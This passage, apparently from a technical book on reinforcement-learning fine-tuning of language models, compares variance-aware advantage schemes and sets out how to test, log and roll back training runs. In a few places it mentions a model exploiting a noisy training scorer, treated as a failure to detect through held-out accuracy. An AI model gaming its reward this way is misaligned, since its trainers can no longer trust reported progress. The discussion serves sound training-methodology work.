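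Because SAW divides by the mean, it gives more weight to rarely met criteria. For a yes-or-no criterion met with probability $p$, the weight is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is nine times as large at $p=0.1$ as at $p=0.9$, although the variance is the same. This can also amplify the judge's errors. If no response meets a criterion but the judge mistakenly accepts 1% of them, that criterion gets about 30 times the weight of one met 90% of the time.

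RVPO penalises variance across criteria within a response, while DVAO and SAW favour variance between responses, so both approaches can be right. Suppose one response is correct and well formatted, one is only correct, one is only well formatted, and one is neither. Correctness varies between these responses, which helps the trainer see what to reinforce, so DVAO and SAW give it weight. The response that is only correct has uneven scores across criteria, so RVPO lowers its advantage from 0 to −0.43 at $\kappa=1$. A trainer who wants balanced responses could favour the first kind of variance and penalise the second. None of the three methods can distinguish real variation from scoring noise, so rescoring a sample is useful with any of them.

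### Worst-case and best-case objectives

Two alternatives to the mean-variance objective focus on the worst outcomes or use an exponential utility. The utility is

$$\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma r}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[r]+\frac\gamma2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\quad\text{for small }\gamma.$$

It approaches the lowest reward as $\gamma$ becomes very negative and the highest as $\gamma$ becomes very large. The soft minimum in RVPO is the same function with a negative $\gamma$, applied across criteria. The table shows how much a small gain in success rate on one prompt increases each objective.

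| Objective | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the worst quarter of responses | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exponential utility, γ = −2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.78 |
| Exponential utility, γ = 2 | 1.78 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Exponential utility never rewards failure, whatever the sign of $\gamma$. The worst-quarter objective gives no weight to any prompt that the model fails more than a quarter of the time. All the risk-averse objectives give the most weight to prompts the model already solves almost every time, which discourages exploration on hard ones.

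*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) claims the opposite, that risk aversion helps exploration. The difference is that RiskPO applies risk aversion across questions. It bundles responses to several questions, adds up their rewards, and gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles. Suppose the lower and upper cut-offs are 2 and 4 and the lowest bundles get double weight. Bundles with scores of 1, 3 and 5 then get advantages of −4, −1 and 0. No bundle gets a positive advantage, so the model learns by moving away from low-scoring responses. That tends to keep its output varied, as Decugis and colleagues found when failures dominated the update.

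Ren and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that their risk-averse update slows the loss of entropy, and they report better results than GRPO in mathematics, code and image reasoning. They also say that bundling gives a training signal on questions the model never solves. Responses to such a question do get nonzero advantages, but these depend only on the answers to the other questions in the bundle, so their contribution to the gradient averages to zero and adds only noise.

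Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, seek risk instead. Their method, RS-GRPO, uses exponential utility with a positive $\gamma$, which gives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac1\gamma\left(\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\frac1G\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}-1\right).$$

They demonstrated the effect on a choice among 100 actions, the best of which was worth 1. The policy started out concentrated around an action worth 0.6. It stayed there under ordinary training, but found the best action when $\gamma$ was 4 or more. Very large values of $\gamma$ slowed learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, RS-GRPO raised the chance that at least one of several responses was correct, while single-response accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

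A risk-seeking objective increases the damage from false positives because it gives the most weight to accepted responses to hard prompts. With $\gamma=2$, a lone accepted response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 1.55, compared with 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. When four of the eight are accepted, each gets 0.38 instead of 0.50.

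## Testing whether a variance-aware scheme helps

Many of the gains reported for variance-aware schemes are only one to three points, and several come from a single training run. A scheme can produce a gain of that size without using the variance it measures. It may change the step size, sample more responses than the baseline, or get a lucky *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the prompts.

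### The arms of the test

A test of a batch multiplier needs three arms.

| Arm | Multiplier for each batch | What comparing the scheme with it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Set from the measured variance | – |
| Baseline | Always 1 | The scheme's total effect |
| Shuffled control | The scheme's own multipliers, in random order | Whether the measured variance matters |

For the shuffled control, the trainer records the multipliers from a run with the scheme and replays them in random order. Their average and spread stay the same, but they no longer depend on the batch. Multipliers often drift during training, so shuffling within blocks of about 50 updates is better because it preserves the drift. For a scheme that weights prompts, the trainer can shuffle the weights among the mixed groups in each batch.

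*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) used a similar control for a method called VEPO, whose weights depend on the probability the model assigns to a response. VEPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.2 points over six mathematics benchmarks with both 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. A version without the dependence on probability, tuned with the same budget, scored 1.4 and 1.2 points lower than VEPO, respectively, so roughly 40% of the gain did not come from the adaptive part of the method.

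Every arm should start from the same checkpoint and use the same number of sampled responses, including any that the trainer discards. Each arm also needs its own learning rate, chosen from the same range with the same number of trial runs. AdamW cancels lasting changes in reward scale but not brief ones, so there is no simple way to convert one arm's learning rate to another's. If the objective includes a drift penalty, its strength needs tuning too.

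The final scores should come from an accurate verifier on new problems, even if training uses a noisy verifier. Otherwise a model that exploits the training verifier may appear to improve. Experimenters should also decide in advance which checkpoint to evaluate, because taking each run's best checkpoint favours the method whose scores fluctuate most.

If a scheme is supposed to suppress scoring noise, the trainer can repeat the test with random errors added to 20% of the rewards. The gain should then be larger. If it is the same, the scheme probably works for some other reason.

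### How many runs a 2-point gain needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the final score between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference between two arms. The number of runs per arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table includes a correction for small samples.

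| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm for a 2-point gain | Runs per arm for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | 6 |
| 1 point | 6 | 17 |
| 2.5 points | 26 | 100 |
| 5 points | 100 | 394 |

*What Broke & Why* assumes a standard deviation of 5 points, but scores averaged over several benchmarks can vary much less. The standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points in *The Illusion of Diversity* and about 0.3 in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), which averaged 14 benchmarks. For a 35-billion-parameter agent in *MLToolBench* (2026), it was 0.6 to 1.0. A standard deviation of one point is therefore a reasonable assumption for a broad average, and it requires six runs per arm. Three arms need 18 runs, and trying three learning rates for each arm adds nine, for a total of 27.

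These estimates come from only three runs per method. If three runs give a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.26 to 3.1. With six runs, the interval narrows to 0.31 to 1.2. It therefore makes sense to repeat the baseline before testing anything else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives the same advice, after finding that scores varied more between repeated fine-tuning runs than with any change to the data or recipe.

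Runs should also differ in their training data. In *WinDOM* (2026), the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the sampled responses. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, combined three draws of training data with eight seeds. The seed alone explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the choice of data and from differences between runs that neither factor explained.

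Detecting a gain over the shuffled control may take more runs than detecting one over the baseline. If only half of a 2-point gain comes from measuring variance, detecting that half takes 17 runs per arm instead of six. More runs also don't make up for a small test set. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, it takes a test set of about 2,000 questions to show that a 2-point difference would hold on new ones.

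The formula does not apply when some runs collapse, because the scores then fall into two clusters. The trainer should keep the collapsed runs in the results and report how many there were. Distinguishing a 30% collapse rate from a 10% one takes about 60 runs per arm, so showing that a scheme improves stability can take more runs than showing that it improves accuracy.

### A learning rate that looks like a scheme's effect

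In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to use simple web pages. They computed advantages by subtracting the group mean from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Across 18 runs, they varied the learning rate, drift penalty, seed, starting model and clipping limits. The agent completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes before this training, and no setting clearly improved on that.

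| Learning rate | Success rate | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 52.7% | +3.6, could be chance |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 49.1% | 0 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 33.3% | about −15 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0% | −49.1 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a scheme that only cut the rate to 30% would have seemed to add about 19 points. At the highest rate, a drift penalty of 0.05 prevented the collapse, and the agent's result on every test episode was the same as before training. In runs where the learning rate gradually warmed up and decayed, a peak rate of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ was safe with groups of eight but caused a collapse with groups of 16.

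The test tasks must also leave room for improvement. Gan and colleagues picked ten other tasks on which the agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. With the same training method, five of six runs raised success on these tasks from 20% to between 32% and 42%. Choosing tasks with low starting scores may have exaggerated the gain, but the result still shows that the training code could improve the agent.

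#### Progress and failure on different clocks

Batch size and learning rate together determine how fast a model learns and when training fails. *Two Clocks* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, making eight updates on each batch and raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. To reach 15% accuracy, training with batches of 4,096 responses took 1.4 times as many responses as training with batches of 512 at the lowest learning rate, and 2.3 times as many at the highest.

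Failure followed a different pattern. Without clipping, training at the highest rate failed after 648 updates with the small batches and after 56 to 80 with the large ones. In both cases, this was after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 responses. The paper's model of failure gives

$$N_{\text{fail}}=C\,\frac{\sqrt b}{\eta},$$

where $N_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of responses sampled before failure, $b$ the number used in each update, $\eta$ the learning rate and $C$ a constant for the model and task. The square-root rule keeps $\sqrt b/\eta$ fixed, which is why both batch sizes failed after similar numbers of responses. Clipping delayed failure, by a factor of about two for small batches and four for large ones.

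By this formula, a scheme that only shortened every step by 30% would delay failure by 43%. The measured dependence on the learning rate was weaker and implies a delay of about 28%. Either way, a test that ended after the unmodified run failed but before the modified one did would make the scheme look more stable.

The length of the test can also affect which arm does better. With clipping and the highest learning rate, the small batches led by up to 9 points early but fell behind when one of their two runs began to fail. A fair test plots accuracy against the number of sampled responses and continues past the point where the baseline usually fails.

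### Gains that disappeared with more seeds

One of the web agent's runs at the lowest learning rate seemed to gain 5.1 points when Gan and colleagues tested it on 275 episodes. A simple paired test gave $p=0.001$, but it treated episodes of the same task as independent. It also measured only one trained model, and testing one model on more episodes cannot show how much another training run would differ. Six new training runs with the same settings averaged 49.7% on the original 55 episodes, almost the same as the starting model's 49.1%.

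In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) found a larger reversal. Lin trained models to write programs in ten consecutive stages of 20 updates, using REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO. A stabiliser called CARE compared each stage's final score with its peak score. After a large drop, CARE could return to the best checkpoint or shorten the next stage.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, CARE led the baseline by 14.1 points over three seeds. After Lin added two more seeds, CARE averaged 13.8% over all five and the baseline 11.8%, a lead of 2 points. The baseline must therefore have won by about 16 points on average with the two new seeds.

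CARE's gain with the 3-billion-parameter model is also less certain than the paper suggests. CARE scored 9.5% and the baseline 4.9%, and Lin gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the difference. Lin computed that interval by resampling only five pairs of runs, which tends to understate uncertainty. The five differences were 11.1, 10.2, 1.7, 1.7 and −1.6 points, and a standard 95% $t$-interval for their mean is −2.4 to 11.7 points.

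### A search over 63 variants of GRPO

In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents invented, programmed and tested 63 variants of GRPO on a small mathematics model. One variant, BN-GRPO, was meant to make training more stable by dividing group-centred rewards by a batch-wide standard deviation. The table gives its results and those of two later variants. The overall score is a weighted average of six benchmarks.

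| Method | Overall | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| BN-GRPO | 44.2 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| AV-GRPO | 50.9 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| VM-AV-GRPO | 52.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

BN-GRPO did not improve results on the hard competition problems and lowered the overall score. This is weak evidence about batch-wide division itself, because BN-GRPO also limited advantages to between −3 and 3 and changed how the drift penalty and a bonus for varied output entered the objective. Every variant also used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which may not have suited all of them.

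AV-GRPO shows why the individual changes need separate tests. Xia and colleagues associate its improvement with "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by the square root of the difference between the mean squared reward and the squared mean reward. That quantity equals the group's standard deviation, which GRPO already divides by. The 3.1-point gain over GRPO must therefore come from AV-GRPO's other changes, such as a stricter format penalty and a minimum divisor, or from chance.

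Picking the best of many variants also inflates the apparent gain. If all 63 variants were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best would score about 2.4 points above the average. VM-AV-GRPO's improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to five more problems out of 30. Rerunning the best variant and the baseline with several new seeds would remove this selection effect.

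### What to log during training

| Quantity | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group variance | Falls as accuracy rises | The model is mastering its prompts |
| Within-group variance | Stays high while accuracy is flat | Much of the variance may be scoring noise |
| Share of tied groups | More groups are all right | The prompts have become too easy |
| Share of tied groups | More groups are all wrong | The prompts are too hard, or the model is getting worse |
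| Gradient norm, before any cap | One spike | An outlier batch to inspect |
| Gradient norm, before any cap | A lasting rise | The steps may be too long |
| Agreement between half-batches | Falls towards zero | Noise dominates, or little is left to learn |
| Distance from the starting policy | A sudden jump | The model's output may be breaking down |
| Clean held-out accuracy | Falls while the training reward rises | The model is exploiting the scorer |

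A flat training reward can have several causes. If few groups are tied, the model may still be improving, since the reward lagged behind real progress by 50 to 100 updates in the runs described in *What Broke & Why*. If most groups are tied and held-out accuracy is also flat, the model needs different prompts or a different reward. If most groups are tied but held-out accuracy is rising, the model is still learning from the mixed groups.

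Real accuracy can also fall without the training reward falling. In one of the book's runs, a search agent's reward stayed near 0.50 while its real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The held-out set has to be large enough to detect such a drop. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

Distance from the starting policy is better measured by comparing the models' outputs than their weights. In the web-agent study, the run whose weights moved furthest had a drift penalty and performed exactly like the starting model. The weights in the collapsed runs moved about half as far. How often the trained agent's most probable next token matched the starting model's was a better measure. The match rate was 100% in the harmless runs, 7% to 50% in the degraded ones and zero in the collapsed ones.

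### When to stop or roll back

Experimenters should fix stopping rules before training begins. *Two Clocks* counts a run as failed when its accuracy drops below half its previous best. If that doesn't happen, it still counts the run as failed when the gradient norm rises above four times its early median and is also above that level in at least three of the next eight batches. The norm alone is not enough, because some runs lost their accuracy without such a rise.

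An experiment can usefully define failure as accuracy falling to half its best value, but that threshold comes too late for a run that someone wants to save. A better reason to stop is a fall in clean accuracy larger than the margin of error in two consecutive evaluations, especially if the training reward is still rising. A lasting rise in the gradient norm or a sudden jump in distance from the starting policy justifies pausing to evaluate immediately, but a single outlier batch or a short flat stretch does not.

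The rule should not compare the latest score with the highest so far. Lin reports that GRPO ended each stage 16.5 points below its peak on average, and REINFORCE 17.6 points below. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because the highest of 20 noisy scores will usually exceed the last one even if the model hasn't changed. Random variation with a standard deviation of 9 points would alone produce a gap of about 17 points.

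Rolling back works best before the damage is severe. In one of Lin's runs, accuracy reached 81% within 50 updates and fell almost to zero by update 200. A 20-update run from the checkpoint at update 50 ended at 81%, while one from update 150 ended at zero. The two runs' average accuracies were much closer, at 27% and 24%, so the final scores probably exaggerate the difference.

Returning to the best checkpoint after every stage and adjusting the next stage's length raised the final score under REINFORCE from 11.8% to 22.2%. Under GRPO, the same three seeds averaged 17.0% with this rule and 18.6% without it. The average with the rule was lower because one run collapsed in the last stage.

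After a rollback, the trainer should restore the optimizer's running averages along with the weights, since the current averages still contain the bad gradients. Without a change before training resumes, such as a lower learning rate or a corrected scorer, the same failure is likely to recur. A comparison between schemes should apply the same rollback rule to every arm and count the responses used before a rollback towards that arm's budget.
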